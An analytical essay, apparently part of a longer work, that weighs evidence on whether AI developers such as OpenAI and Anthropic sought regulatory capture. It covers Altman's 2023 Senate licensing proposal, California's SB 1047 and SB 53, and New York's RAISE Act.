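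Senator Jon Ossoff asked Altman who would need a licence. Altman said the easiest threshold to set would be an amount of computation, though the number would have to change and might fall as developers found more efficient algorithms. He preferred a threshold based on what a model could do. When asked for examples, he named a model that could manipulate a person's behaviour or beliefs, and one that could help create novel biological agents. He said start-ups, researchers and open-source developers with less capable models would come under a different framework. He told Senator Peter Welch that the regulatory pressure should fall on OpenAI, Google and the few others in the lead, though smaller developers would still have to follow some rules because a small model can also do great harm. He told Senator Mazie Hirono that the models of 2023 didn't need licensing, which was meant for future systems.

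Altman did not ask for a law requiring every start-up to get a licence, although some of his critics wrote as if he had. But his assurances left room for doubt. A computation threshold that falls over time will reach smaller companies, and the manipulation threshold was even vaguer. Earlier in the hearing, Altman had called the power of "these models" to persuade and manipulate one of his greatest concerns, so a regulator could have applied that threshold to products already on sale. He was improvising, though, and had asked to send Ossoff a considered answer later.

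OpenAI also had a head start on the tests. It had spent more than six months evaluating GPT-4, its latest model, before releasing it, and Altman told Senator Josh Hawley that he wanted to build on the standards OpenAI had developed for that release. Building on those standards would have suited OpenAI commercially, but a witness whose company had just run such tests and thought they worked could be expected to propose the same thing.

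Kennedy asked whether Altman would be qualified to administer the rules. Altman said he loved his current job but offered to recommend people who could. He added that he had no equity in OpenAI. The company had investors, however, including Microsoft, which had announced a multibillion-dollar investment in January. OpenAI capped their profits, but this did not remove the commercial motive.

### Warnings at the hearing

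The senators heard about the risk of capture from their own witnesses. When Welch asked what could go wrong with a new agency, Altman said that it might slow American companies while China advanced, or impose a burden "a company like us could handle but a smaller one couldn't". Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a persistent critic of OpenAI's technology, then named regulatory capture. He feared a law that looked like action but did nothing except keep out small companies. Marcus still supported an agency, and wanted a safety review before any company released a model to 100 million people.

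Hawley thought agencies were normally captured, so instead of creating one he proposed letting anyone harmed by generative AI sue in federal court. A court is harder for an industry to capture than a specialised regulator, but Marcus replied that lawsuits can take a decade or more. They also come after the harm, which is a serious drawback if the harm is a catastrophe. The subcommittee's chair, Richard Blumenthal, worried instead about a new agency's resources, and told the companies that "you guys will run circles around them" if it lacked money and scientific expertise.

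IBM opposed the new agency. Its chief privacy officer, Christina Montgomery, wanted existing regulators to control particular uses of AI, with the strictest rules for the riskiest uses. Large companies were therefore divided, as Carpenter and Moss would expect with an entry barrier. IBM's opposition doesn't clear OpenAI of the charge of regulatory capture, because IBM was not among the leaders in building frontier models and had less to gain from limits on who could build them.

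### The investors' charge

Marc Andreessen, co-founder of Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a venture capital firm that backs AI start-ups, did the most to spread the accusation. Three weeks after the hearing, in *Why AI Will Save the World*, Andreessen (2023) used Yandle's bootleggers and Baptists to describe the people calling for AI regulation. The Baptists sincerely believed in the danger, while the bootleggers were chief executives who would make more money if the government created a cartel of approved AI vendors, protected from start-ups and open source. He thought the bootleggers usually win. He named no bill, and he opposed any regulatory barrier to open-source AI, not just licences.

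Andreessen's main precedent was the Dodd-Frank Act, the American banking law of 2010. He argued that the big banks had co-opted it, since the banks that were "too big to fail" in 2008 had grown much larger. But their growth doesn't show what they intended, and it could have had other causes, including mergers during the crisis.

Andreessen also counted people who were paid to warn about AI as bootleggers. But Yandle's bootlegger profits from the rule itself, and a researcher who studies AI risks may earn the same whether or not Congress requires licences. If any financial interest in the debate makes someone a bootlegger, then Andreessen is one too. The writer Alan Jacobs made this point in notes on a copy of the essay, where he wrote that Andreessen gets paid more the more AI succeeds.

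Andreessen acknowledged that impugning motives wasn't enough, and also argued that the danger was unreal. Software has no desires, he wrote, so the idea that it might decide to kill people is a category error. He accepted that terrorists and thieves might misuse AI, but said that what they would do with it is already illegal. Most of the dispute over licensing depends on whether he is right. If he is, a licence brings costs and almost no safety, whatever Altman's motives were. If he is wrong, a licence could be worth having even if its holders profit from it. His argument is weakest on misuse, because a law against making biological weapons punishes the maker, while a licence is meant to stop a model from helping to make one.

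Andreessen said in a podcast that July that big companies wanted "a government-protected cartel" and were lobbying against open source as well as start-ups (Confino, 2023, *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen rips the 'big companies' that want to regulate*). A spokesperson for his firm, Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), declined to say which companies he meant, which makes the claim hard to check. Andreessen himself sat on the board of one big company, Meta, which released the weights of its Llama 2 model a week after Confino's article appeared. a16z has since built a political operation, and *The Precautionary Empire*, which it published, cites the same bootleggers-and-Baptists dynamic as the reason for it.

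In a talk that September titled "2,851 Miles", his figure for the distance between Silicon Valley and Washington, Bill Gurley of the venture capital firm Benchmark placed the charge in a longer history of regulatory capture. He cited Stigler and gave examples from telecommunications, medical records and Covid tests. Americans were paying far more than Germans for the tests, which he blamed on US regulators approving so few of them. Near the end, he warned that the leading AI companies had gone to Washington unusually early and were spreading a negative message about open source because it was their biggest threat. He was objecting to whatever rules those companies might obtain, more than to any particular text. Benchmark makes its money when young companies displace old ones, so a rule that protected incumbents would hurt it. Gurley's examples show that capture is a reasonable worry, but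 they are not evidence about what OpenAI did.

A libertarian article on Econlib addressed Altman's proposal directly the following year. Samuel Crombie, a start-up founder who had worked on AI at Microsoft, and Jack Nicastro, of the Foundation for Economic Education and the Cato Institute, argued that the cost of chips and staff already made it difficult to enter the market and that capture would make it "virtually impossible". They said OpenAI could protect its profits by continuing to improve ChatGPT, or more cheaply by having the government reduce the number of competitors. This explains a possible motive clearly, but Crombie and Nicastro didn't discuss Altman's threshold or his assurances to small developers, and readers can't judge which entrants the licence would have stopped without those details. For a company that could afford tens of thousands of chips at about $40,000 each, the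 price they cite, a long delay would probably have been a more serious obstacle than the cost of applying.

### Were the extinction warnings a lobbying tactic?

Two weeks after the hearing, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Altman signed it, as did Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, and Geoffrey Hinton, one of the scientists who developed modern neural networks. In late October, as governments prepared for an AI safety summit in Britain, two other prominent researchers accused the companies of using such fears to get favourable rules.

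Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, wrote on X that Altman, Hassabis and Amodei were "attempting to perform a regulatory capture of the AI industry". He told the physicist Max Tegmark that Tegmark, Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, another leading AI researcher, were giving ammunition to people who wanted to ban open AI research. LeCun thought such a ban would leave a few companies in control of AI. Meta had a stake in the matter, since publishing model weights was central to its strategy. Altman had not proposed a ban, and had told the Senate he wanted to leave room for open source. But a licence that required developers to keep control of a model after release could have effectively banned open models above the threshold.

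Andrew Ng, a co-founder of Google's AI research group Google Brain, made a similar claim to the *Australian Financial Review*. He said that some large technology companies would rather not compete with open source and were therefore creating fear of human extinction. He objected specifically to licensing, which he considered a burdensome and ineffective way to make AI safer. Ng ran a fund that builds AI start-ups, which would benefit from cheap open models.

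Hinton replied that he had left Google so that he could speak freely about the threat, which didn't fit the theory of a conspiracy by big technology companies. His departure is good evidence of his sincerity, because he gave up a position at one of the companies that supposedly gained from the fear and continued to warn about the threat. It is weak evidence about Altman's motives, because an executive could give the same warning out of self-interest. Ng answered that he didn't doubt Hinton's sincerity but thought the warnings were mistaken and were encouraging bad laws. By then, he and Hinton were mostly disagreeing about the size of the risk.

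Hassabis told CNBC that he disagreed with most of what LeCun had said. He argued that governments should prepare for present harms, misuse by bad actors and the longer-term risks of more powerful systems, and that they should start before those longer-term risks arrived. His position is reasonable, but his denial is weak evidence of his motive, since an executive who wanted to keep out competitors would also deny it.

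Marcus, who had no reason to flatter Altman, told the senators that he could see from the next seat that Altman was sincere about his fears. Such impressions are weak evidence. What Altman wrote before he had a company to protect is more informative. In early 2015, months before he co-founded OpenAI, he published two blog posts that called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence and urged governments to regulate its development. That May, he told Elon Musk in a private email, later released in litigation, that the AI project he had in mind would aggressively support all regulation. Altman therefore wanted regulation before he had a market position, though he may have found that view easier to hold once it was also good for business.

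### Present harms and market power

Critics on the left complained instead that talk of hypothetical future minds distracted from the ways companies were already exploiting workers, taking data without permission and concentrating power in a few hands. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and colleagues with whom they had written a well-known critique of large language models made this argument in March 2023, in response to an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. They wanted more regulation, beginning with transparency about training data. Gebru's interest was partly personal, as she had lost her job at Google in a dispute over the critique, though Google said she had resigned.

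Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, applied a similar argument to the Senate. She analysed six hearings that Blumenthal's subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, which included 21 witnesses and 15 hours of testimony. The witnesses came overwhelmingly from the technology industry, and Leach argues that they shaped how senators understood AI and which kinds of regulation seemed feasible. The legal scholar James Kwak calls this sort of influence cultural capture. Cultural capture is hard to fit into Carpenter and Moss's standard, because people who share an industry's assumptions may pass them on without intending to bend policy.

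The May hearing gives limited support to the claim of distraction. Senators asked about jobs, elections, songwriters' royalties, local newspapers, privacy and the safety of children. Near the end Marcus said they had "hardly talked at all about long-term risk", and Altman agreed that most of the time had gone to current risks. The hearing gives more support to the complaint about market power. Senator Cory Booker raised corporate concentration twice, but Blumenthal listed monopoly among the subjects the hearing hadn't covered. Altman told Booker that having few companies at the frontier had dangers but also benefits, since the government would have fewer to watch. A regulator might well agree, but the remark also shows how a safety argument can make concentration seem acceptable.

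The critics on the left and the venture capitalists disagreed about what protects incumbents. Leach cites Amba Kak and colleagues, who argued in 2023 that nearly every AI start-up depended on Microsoft, Amazon or Google for computing power and access to customers. If they were right, defeating the licence would have left the market about as concentrated as before. The remedy would be competition law or public control of the infrastructure, and Andreessen wanted neither.

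### The researchers' case for a licence

In July 2023, Anderljung and colleagues published the most careful defence of licensing. Three of the six researchers who led the work were at the accused companies, two at OpenAI and one at Google DeepMind. The paper lists 24 contributors, who did not necessarily endorse every claim.

Anderljung and colleagues pointed out that governments already require permission to run an airline, a power station or a bank, or to sell a new drug. A licence to release a model might not be enough, because a developer may use the model internally for months before release, and someone could steal it in that time. They therefore considered a second licence for development, which would require good security and a risk assessment before training began. They compared it with the special certificates that American law requires for testing experimental aircraft.

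They also thought licences were justified only for the most dangerous activities, and only if other forms of regulation seemed inadequate. They said that licensing the models of 2023 might be excessive. They suggested subsidies to help smaller organisations comply, which is hard to reconcile with an aim of keeping those organisations out.

Anderljung and colleagues warned that capture might happen if officials know much less about AI than the companies do, because they would then depend on the companies for information and gradually adopt their views. The remedies they listed include a wide range of interest groups in rulemaking, independent experts, regular reviews of the rules, rotation of staff, and a waiting period before officials can take jobs with companies they regulated. They added that regulation can strengthen incumbents even when the regulator is competent, and that its designers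 should actively work against this.

These precautions are sensible, but they conflict. The agency would need people who understand frontier models, and in 2023 many of them worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic. A long waiting period between industry and government jobs would make them harder to recruit, and without them the agency would have the weakness that Blumenthal described. This conflict, which the paper doesn't resolve, is a better objection to licensing than most speculation about Altman's motives.

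### The proposal fails and OpenAI changes its mind

Congress has not passed a licensing law, although Blumenthal and Hawley published a framework in September 2023 that included licences from an independent oversight body. In an executive order that October, President Biden asked the developers of the largest models to report to the government but did not make them wait for permission. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Nobody needed a licence, so no competitor stayed out of the market for lack of one. By Carpenter and Moss's definition there was no capture, and critics could allege at most an attempt.

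On 8 May 2025 Altman told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before companies released powerful AI systems would be "disastrous" for American leadership. He had once requested such a requirement himself, but now wanted a light federal framework. In March OpenAI had proposed a voluntary partnership with the federal government.

Altman had changed his position. In 2023 he had wanted licences only for models more capable than those of the time, but this does not reconcile the two positions, because the models had since improved greatly. In February 2025 OpenAI reported that its systems were on the cusp of helping novices create known biological threats. The threshold Altman had suggested to Ossoff concerned novel agents, but the systems were close enough to it that someone who still held his 2023 view should have been preparing for licences.

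The reversal, which many people took as proof that the original request was insincere, is hard to reconcile with the theory that OpenAI wanted licences to keep out competitors. OpenAI had more rivals than in 2023, including the Chinese company DeepSeek, which had released a strong open-weight model in January 2025 that customers could use cheaply. If OpenAI's goal was a barrier to entry, it now had more reason to want one. Defenders of the theory can reply that the Trump administration would never have granted it, or that OpenAI had come to expect that approval would delay its own products more than it hurt its competitors. Either reply may be true, but each needs separate evidence.

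The reversal fits better with the suspicion that Altman never expected a licensing law. Asking for one earned him a friendly hearing and a reputation for responsibility, with little downside as long as Congress did nothing. That would have been a cynical use of the safety argument, but one meant to win goodwill, or perhaps to head off tougher rules, rather than to exclude start-ups. OpenAI's lobbying in Brussels for lighter duties under the European AI Act somewhat supports this reading.

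An honest change of mind would look much the same from outside. Altman had already warned in 2023 that regulation might let China get ahead, and by 2025 that fear dominated the debate in Washington. He might have lost confidence in regulators, or commercial pressure might have changed what he believed without his noticing. To choose between these accounts, we would need to know what OpenAI's executives said to each other in spring 2023 about the licence they expected, the rivals it would affect and the likelihood that Congress would act.

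## California's SB 1047, the bill most large developers opposed

In February 2024, California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, a bill about catastrophic risks from the largest AI models. Advocacy groups had pressed him to make companies get a licence before training models above a certain size. He refused because he didn't want the government deciding which models companies could train, according to Transformer's *Wiener*, a report on a town hall he held that year. His bill let developers decide for themselves whether a model was safe enough to release, but it required them to follow a written safety plan and allowed lawsuits against them if they were careless. Critics called the bill a gift to the largest AI companies, but most of those companies opposed it.

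### What the bill required

In its final form, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered a new model only if its training took more than 10^26 operations and the computing power cost more than $100 million at average market prices. From 2027 a state agency would have updated the number of operations, but the dollar figure could have changed only with inflation. Cheaper chips would therefore have exempted models from the law instead of bringing smaller companies under it. If the cost of a training run had fallen from $120 million to $60 million, the law would no longer have covered new models trained that way, however many operations the training took.

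Before training, a developer had to protect the model against theft, make sure it could shut the model down, and adopt a plan for testing whether the model could cause or enable a "critical harm". Critical harms were mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and similarly grave harms, such as a cyberattack on critical infrastructure that did at least $500 million of damage. The developer could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. It had to report safety incidents to the state attorney general within 72 hours and, from 2026, hire an outside auditor every year. It also had to publish redacted copies of the safety plan and the audit report.

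The attorney general could seek damages, plus a penalty if a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. The penalty could reach 10% of the cost of the training computation for a first violation and 30% for a later one. For a model trained with $100 million of computation, those limits would be $10 million and $30 million. A court would consider the quality of a developer's safety plan, and how it compared with plans for similarly powerful models, when judging whether the developer had taken reasonable care.

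A nine-member Board of Frontier Models would approve changes to the computation thresholds. One seat was for the AI industry and one for the open-source community, but no member could have a financial interest in a company the board regulated.

For open-weight models, the final text limited the shutdown duty to copies the developer controlled. Someone who fine-tuned a covered model took on a developer's duties only if they used at least 3×10^25 operations and more than $10 million of computing power. Before release, the original developer had to assess what others might do to the model, including removing its safeguards, and could be liable if the model materially helped cause a catastrophe. Liability for other people's misuse could discourage a company from publishing its weights.

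### How the text changed

The first version of the bill also covered models that performed about as well as those above the computation threshold, according to *California's Gift to Big Tech* (2024), a commentary from The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. That clause was a serious barrier to entry because it would have applied to a small developer that found a cheap way to match the leaders, and such a developer would be their most threatening competitor. Wiener removed the clause by June and added the $100 million floor.

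Legislators made the next big changes to the bill on 15 August, including some that Anthropic had proposed three weeks earlier. Anthropic (2024) had written to the chair of the Assembly Appropriations Committee that it did not support the bill as it stood, but would if legislators made all the changes it proposed.

| Anthropic's request | Final bill |
|---|---|
| No penalties before a catastrophe, except over missing or false safety plans and imminent catastrophic risks | Penalties only for harm or an imminent threat, but courts can still order a company to stop a violation |
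| No Frontier Model Division, a proposed new regulator | No division, but an existing agency takes over its main tasks |
| Quality of the safety plan counts in deciding liability | Included |
| No mention of perjury | Perjury provision removed |
| No rule requiring uniform prices for AI models and cloud computing | Pricing rule removed |
| People who modify a model become responsible above $10 million or 10% of the original model's cost, whichever is greater | Responsible above $10 million |
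| No identity checks on large cloud-computing customers | Checks kept |
| 15 days to report a safety incident | 72 hours |

Others besides Anthropic had asked for these changes. Founders organised by the start-up incubator Y Combinator had complained about the perjury provision. Calvin, a lawyer at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors, wrote in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* that both start-ups and larger companies had objected to the pricing rule. Wiener told the Carnegie Endowment (2024) that the $10 million threshold reflected the concerns of open-source developers.

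Wiener also said the amendments took Anthropic's concerns into account, according to the Los Angeles Times' *This controversial California AI bill was amended to quell Silicon Valley fears* (2024). Russell Wald of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI complained that the changes would "appease a couple of leading AI companies" but do little for universities and open-source developers.

### The case that it favoured incumbents

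The Heritage Foundation's commentary predicted "insurmountable barriers to entry," arguing that developers with few resources couldn't cope with the reporting duties. It mentioned the bill's $100 million cost threshold but didn't explain how such a developer would spend that much on one model. It also claimed that Big Tech was covertly behind many state AI bills, but didn't name a company that had asked for SB 1047.

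Andreessen Horowitz (2024), which had investments in nearly 100 AI developers, made a more detailed case in a letter to Wiener on 2 August. It argued that big software companies have large legal teams, while start-ups would have to pay outside counsel, "to the benefit of big tech". This fixed-cost argument matters only if the bill covered start-ups. As evidence that it did, the firm pointed out that several of its companies had raised well over $100 million to train models. But the bill counted the cost of computation for a single model, and money raised from investors also pays for staff, data and failed experiments.

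The letter also named three existing models above 3×10^25 operations and predicted that the number of covered models would at least triple within a year. This was the wrong threshold, because the bill applied it to the further training of a model it already covered, and a new model had to exceed 10^26. The firm had a stronger case when it objected that the draft set no minimum cost for modifying a model, and that the shutdown duty seemed to include copies outside the developer's control. The final text addressed both objections.

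The best argument that the bill would favour incumbents concerned open-weight models. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the US House science committee, wrote to Wiener that small companies had access to advanced models only because bigger companies released them, and that the original developers would stop doing so if they were liable for misuse (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). She didn't allege capture, and said she was confident of Wiener's good intentions. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, co-director of the Stanford institute, which receives some funding from Google and IBM, said that the bill "might protect the Big Tech", according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill*. The AI Alliance, whose members include Meta and IBM, predicted that the bill would increase reliance on proprietary systems. Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging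 Face (2024) warned Wiener that it would harm the open-source community.

Their concern was plausible, but it depended on what a few companies, above all Meta, would do. Ion Stoica, a co-founder of the AI company Databricks, predicted that if the bill passed, foreign open models, probably Chinese ones, would overtake American ones within a year. Three of the six best open models already came from China, according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024), so American developers were losing ground even without the bill.

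### What the large companies wanted

In June, Meta's deputy chief privacy officer, Rob Sherman, wrote to Wiener that the bill placed "unrealistic obligations on open source providers" and required safety tests for which no benchmarks existed, according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*. Google told legislators that the bill would make California one of the world's least favourable places to develop AI.

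On 21 August OpenAI (2024) opposed the bill in a letter from its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon. He argued that weapons risks and competition with China were national matters, so the federal government should regulate frontier models. Wiener replied that OpenAI "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). Wiener was nearly right, because Kwon objected to state officials enforcing the safety plans but not to what the plans had to contain.

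The same day, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Governor Gavin Newsom in a letter that the amended bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though the company wasn't certain. Anthropic (2024) called the burden feasible for companies like itself and said the bill largely exempted smaller ones. Elon Musk, who had founded the AI developer xAI the year before, supported the bill a few days later. He called the decision a "tough call" that would upset some people, Fortune (2024) reported.

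The blog Astral Codex Ten, which supported the bill, concluded that the opposition of OpenAI, Meta and Google had proved the capture theorists "exactly wrong". The opposition is good evidence against one version of the charge, that the large developers as a group wanted this bill to protect them. Nobody has produced evidence that they were bluffing, and a bluff would have backfired, since they got the veto they asked for.

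Meta's opposition is the weakest part of this evidence. If the bill would have helped closed developers by discouraging open weights, it would also have hurt Meta, so we would expect Meta to object. OpenAI and Google kept their best models closed and would have gained, so their opposition is stronger evidence. Musk's support also fits the theory poorly because xAI was a newcomer, though he may have thought it could afford to comply.

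The opposition of most large developers does not show how SB 1047 would have affected competition. A company can oppose a rule that would help it because it misjudges the rule or because the costs come before the benefits. Lofgren could have been right about open models even if every large developer opposed the bill.

The bill might also have helped one company at the others' expense, most obviously Anthropic. Anthropic had published the industry's first policy of the kind the bill required, and it asked for the clause that tied liability to the quality of such policies. That clause could have favoured Anthropic over a newcomer with no policy, though OpenAI and Google DeepMind had similar policies. But Anthropic also asked for changes that a company trying to keep out competitors would have opposed. It wanted a power to raise the threshold for covered models, so that the law would apply to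 fewer of them, and a more generous exemption for people who modify them.

Companies can also oppose a bill to get a milder law. Kwon wanted federal rules, but Congress had passed none, and Amodei doubted that it would act in time. A business coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce also asked for a national approach, and the chamber's *Floor Alert* (2024) said that no amendment could fix the bill. OpenAI may have sincerely preferred federal rules, since Altman had asked for a federal licence in 2023. But defeating the bill left the company with no such rules, state or federal, in the meantime. If the bill would have benefited the public, its defeat looks more like corrosive capture than like the entry barrier the critics described.

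### Did Anthropic weaken the bill?

Consumer Watchdog, an advocacy group, said Anthropic had recommended looser legal liability, among other changes. According to Silicon Republic's *California amends AI safety bill after Anthropic suggestions*, the amendments removed most of the power the bill would have given the attorney general to sue over negligent safety practices before any catastrophe.

Anthropic argued that nobody yet knew which precautions worked. Its own safety policy was less than a year old, and applying it to a product launch had exposed many ambiguities. If the state set standards too early, companies might spend their effort on the wrong precautions. Anthropic proposed instead that the law hold companies responsible for catastrophes they helped to cause, which would give them a reason to find out what worked.

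Lawsuits are a limited deterrent because a company can't pay more than it owns. A developer worth $5 billion would lose no more from a catastrophe that did $50 billion of damage than from one that did $5 billion, so the threat of a lawsuit is weakest, relative to the damage, for the worst disasters. Penalising carelessness before it causes harm would help fill that gap, if officials could recognise carelessness.

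The evidence of influence is stronger here than in most accusations of capture. Anthropic asked for the change in writing, the amended bill met most of its request, and Wiener acknowledged the company's concerns. But whether the change harmed the public depends on how well California officials could have judged safety practices in 2024. If they could have judged them competently, the change was in the direction of corrosive capture, although Carpenter and Moss would also require Anthropic to have known that it was working against the public interest. Anthropic's letter presented the change as better for safety, and no evidence has emerged that its executives believed otherwise, though the change also reduced their legal risk.

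Some of Anthropic's other requests were technical. It wanted to remove wording that might have barred outsiders from testing a model until someone had already tested it. It pointed out that a developer can't describe every test in detail before a training run that lasts months, and the final bill required those details before release instead. Its request that companies publish their safety plans made the bill stronger. But the longer deadline it wanted for reporting incidents and the narrower whistleblower protections it proposed would have left the state knowing less about what happened inside the companies. Legislators kept the 72-hour deadline, and Amodei complained in his August letter that the whistleblower provisions were still too broad.

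Even if the new limits on enforcement were a mistake, the capture was probably weak in Carpenter and Moss's sense. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund wanted a strong law and still preferred the amended bill to none. Anthropic did not get the bill it wanted either, and was still criticising the "prescriptive technical mandates" in SB 1047 when it endorsed Wiener's next bill a year later.

### Newsom's veto

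The Assembly passed the bill by 49 votes to 15, and the Senate gave final approval the next day. Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. In his veto message, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public "a false sense of security" because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous or more so. He also criticised the bill for imposing strict standards on even the most basic functions of a large system, regardless of whether it was used for high-risk purposes.

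Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on the grounds that it covered too few kinds of model. That objection is hard to reconcile with the claim that the bill would crush small developers. Andreessen Horowitz had wanted the veto, but Newsom's reasoning should have worried the firm, because a law that followed it might have reached start-ups that SB 1047 left alone.

Newsom's veto message doesn't show whether lobbying by the large developers was decisive. He began it by noting that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, so he clearly had the industry's importance in mind. But eight of the state's Democratic members of Congress and former House speaker Nancy Pelosi had also urged a veto, and some academics had opposed the bill for their own reasons. To call the veto corrosive capture, an accuser would have to show that the companies' lobbying made an appreciable difference.

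Newsom promised to keep working on legislation and convened a group of experts to advise on it. Wiener's next bill, SB 53, still applied to large developers and didn't extend the rules to small models, although the veto message might have suggested doing so. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) described the bill as "much narrower than its predecessor".

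## California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the attack on Anthropic

SB 53 requires large developers to tell the public how they manage the worst risks, and the state can fine them for not doing what they said. It leaves out most of what they had fought in SB 1047, and it does not forbid the release of a dangerous model or require an outside audit. Governor Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025. Two weeks later David Sacks, the White House adviser known as its AI czar, accused Anthropic of pursuing regulatory capture. Anthropic was the only major developer that had endorsed the bill. In December New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed a similar law, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act.

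### What the two laws require

Both laws cover companies that have trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations. Most of the duties fall only on "large frontier developers", whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. That figure includes the revenue of any company that controls the developer, so a start-up owned by a large technology company can't use the lighter rules.

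The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires large developers to publish a "frontier AI framework" explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, protect their model weights and use outside evaluators. A risk is catastrophic if a model could materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. Developers must summarise their risk assessments when they release a new model and, about every three months, send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risks from models they use internally.

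A frontier developer with less revenue has far fewer duties. When it releases a model, it must publish a short report with details such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. It must also report serious safety incidents within 15 days, and it may not mislead the public about catastrophic risk or punish safety staff who report a danger. Under the full text in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), only the attorney general can seek civil penalties, which are capped at $1 million per violation and apply only to large developers.

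The final text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* follows California's closely. New York gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and allows a penalty of up to $3 million for a repeat violation. The act also creates an office in the Department of Financial Services that can add reporting requirements. A large developer may not build or operate a frontier model in the state unless it has filed a statement naming its main owners and paid its share of the office's costs. This requirement resembles the registration Altman mentioned in his 2023 written testimony. The act doesn't require a company to pass a safety test before filing.

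Both bills were stricter before their final amendments. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed the cuts to SB 53. In New York, Hochul signed the RAISE Act on the understanding that legislators would amend it in January, according to the National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026). Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* and MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* describe the changes.

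| | SB 53, earlier version | SB 53, final | RAISE Act, earlier version | RAISE Act, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who counts as a large developer | Revenue above $100 million | Revenue above $500 million | Computing costs above $5 million for one model and $100 million in total | Revenue above $500 million |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million | $1 million | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
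| Outside audits | From 2030 | None | In early drafts | None |
| Time to report an incident | 15 days | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |

The new revenue thresholds helped smaller companies, especially in New York, where the original test would have covered a start-up that had spent heavily on computing but had little revenue. Large companies benefited from the lower penalties and the removal of the audits.

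California legislators made the cuts to address opponents' concerns, according to the Assembly committee, and the opponents were mainly business groups such as TechNet and the Chamber of Progress. The governor's expert group had emphasised independent evaluation, so dropping the audits moved the bill away from a published account of the public interest and towards the industry's position. This is stronger initial evidence of corrosive capture than most accusers have. Proving the charge would still require evidence of who asked for the change and why, and legislators may simply have thought that dropping a duty beginning in 2030 was a minor concession.

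### Clark's essay and Sacks's reply

On 13 October 2025 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic and its head of policy, published *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (Clark, 2025), a speech he had given at a conference in Berkeley. He recalled seeing frightening shapes in his bedroom as a child and turning on the light to find a pile of clothes. With AI, he said, the light reveals "a real and mysterious creature". He said he was "deeply afraid" because companies were growing powerful systems they did not fully understand, and those systems were starting to help build their successors.

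His policy request was mild by comparison. He wanted the public to force AI companies to publish data about jobs, mental health, child safety and systems whose goals differ from what people intended. He did not mention licences or SB 53. But a suspicious reader could point to his remark that a public crisis gives policymakers "air cover for more ambitious things", and to his advice to have policy ideas ready for such a crisis.

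Sacks replied on X the next day. He wrote that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and was "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem", as Pietsch (2025) reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*.

Clark called the attack "perplexing". He said Anthropic would have preferred a federal standard and had backed SB 53 only because Washington was slow, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. He compared transparency rules to the labels on food and medicine. He argued that simple rules, with thresholds to protect start-ups, could benefit everyone and might prevent a restrictive reaction like the one he thought had damaged the nuclear industry.

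A week after Sacks's post, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a longer reply, *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (2025). He said he strongly agreed with Vice President JD Vance's recent comments on AI. Nextgov's *Anthropic CEO defends support for AI regulations, alignment with Trump policies* (2025) quotes him as wanting the subject to be "a matter of policy over politics".

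Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, called Anthropic "one of the good guys" and disclosed that his venture capital firm, Greylock, had invested in it (Nolan, 2025, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*). Sacks responded by attacking Hoffman's political donations, and Elon Musk, whose company xAI competes with Anthropic, endorsed Sacks. We learn little about the laws from this exchange. Clark's point about thresholds is more useful because anyone can compare it with the statutes.

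### Did Anthropic cause the state bills?

Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, had already written SB 1047, which Anthropic declined to support until legislators amended it. The advocacy groups Encode, the Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action sponsored SB 53. The state Senate passed an early version 37 to 0 in May 2025. In July Wiener rewrote the bill to use the findings of the governor's expert group, according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*.

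The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025) doesn't list Anthropic among the supporters that staff had verified by 9 September. The Assembly committee's analysis of 11 September includes a letter of support from the company, but by then the bill was almost finished. The endorsement may still have helped persuade Newsom, who had vetoed SB 1047, to sign it, but that wouldn't make Anthropic principally responsible for the bill.

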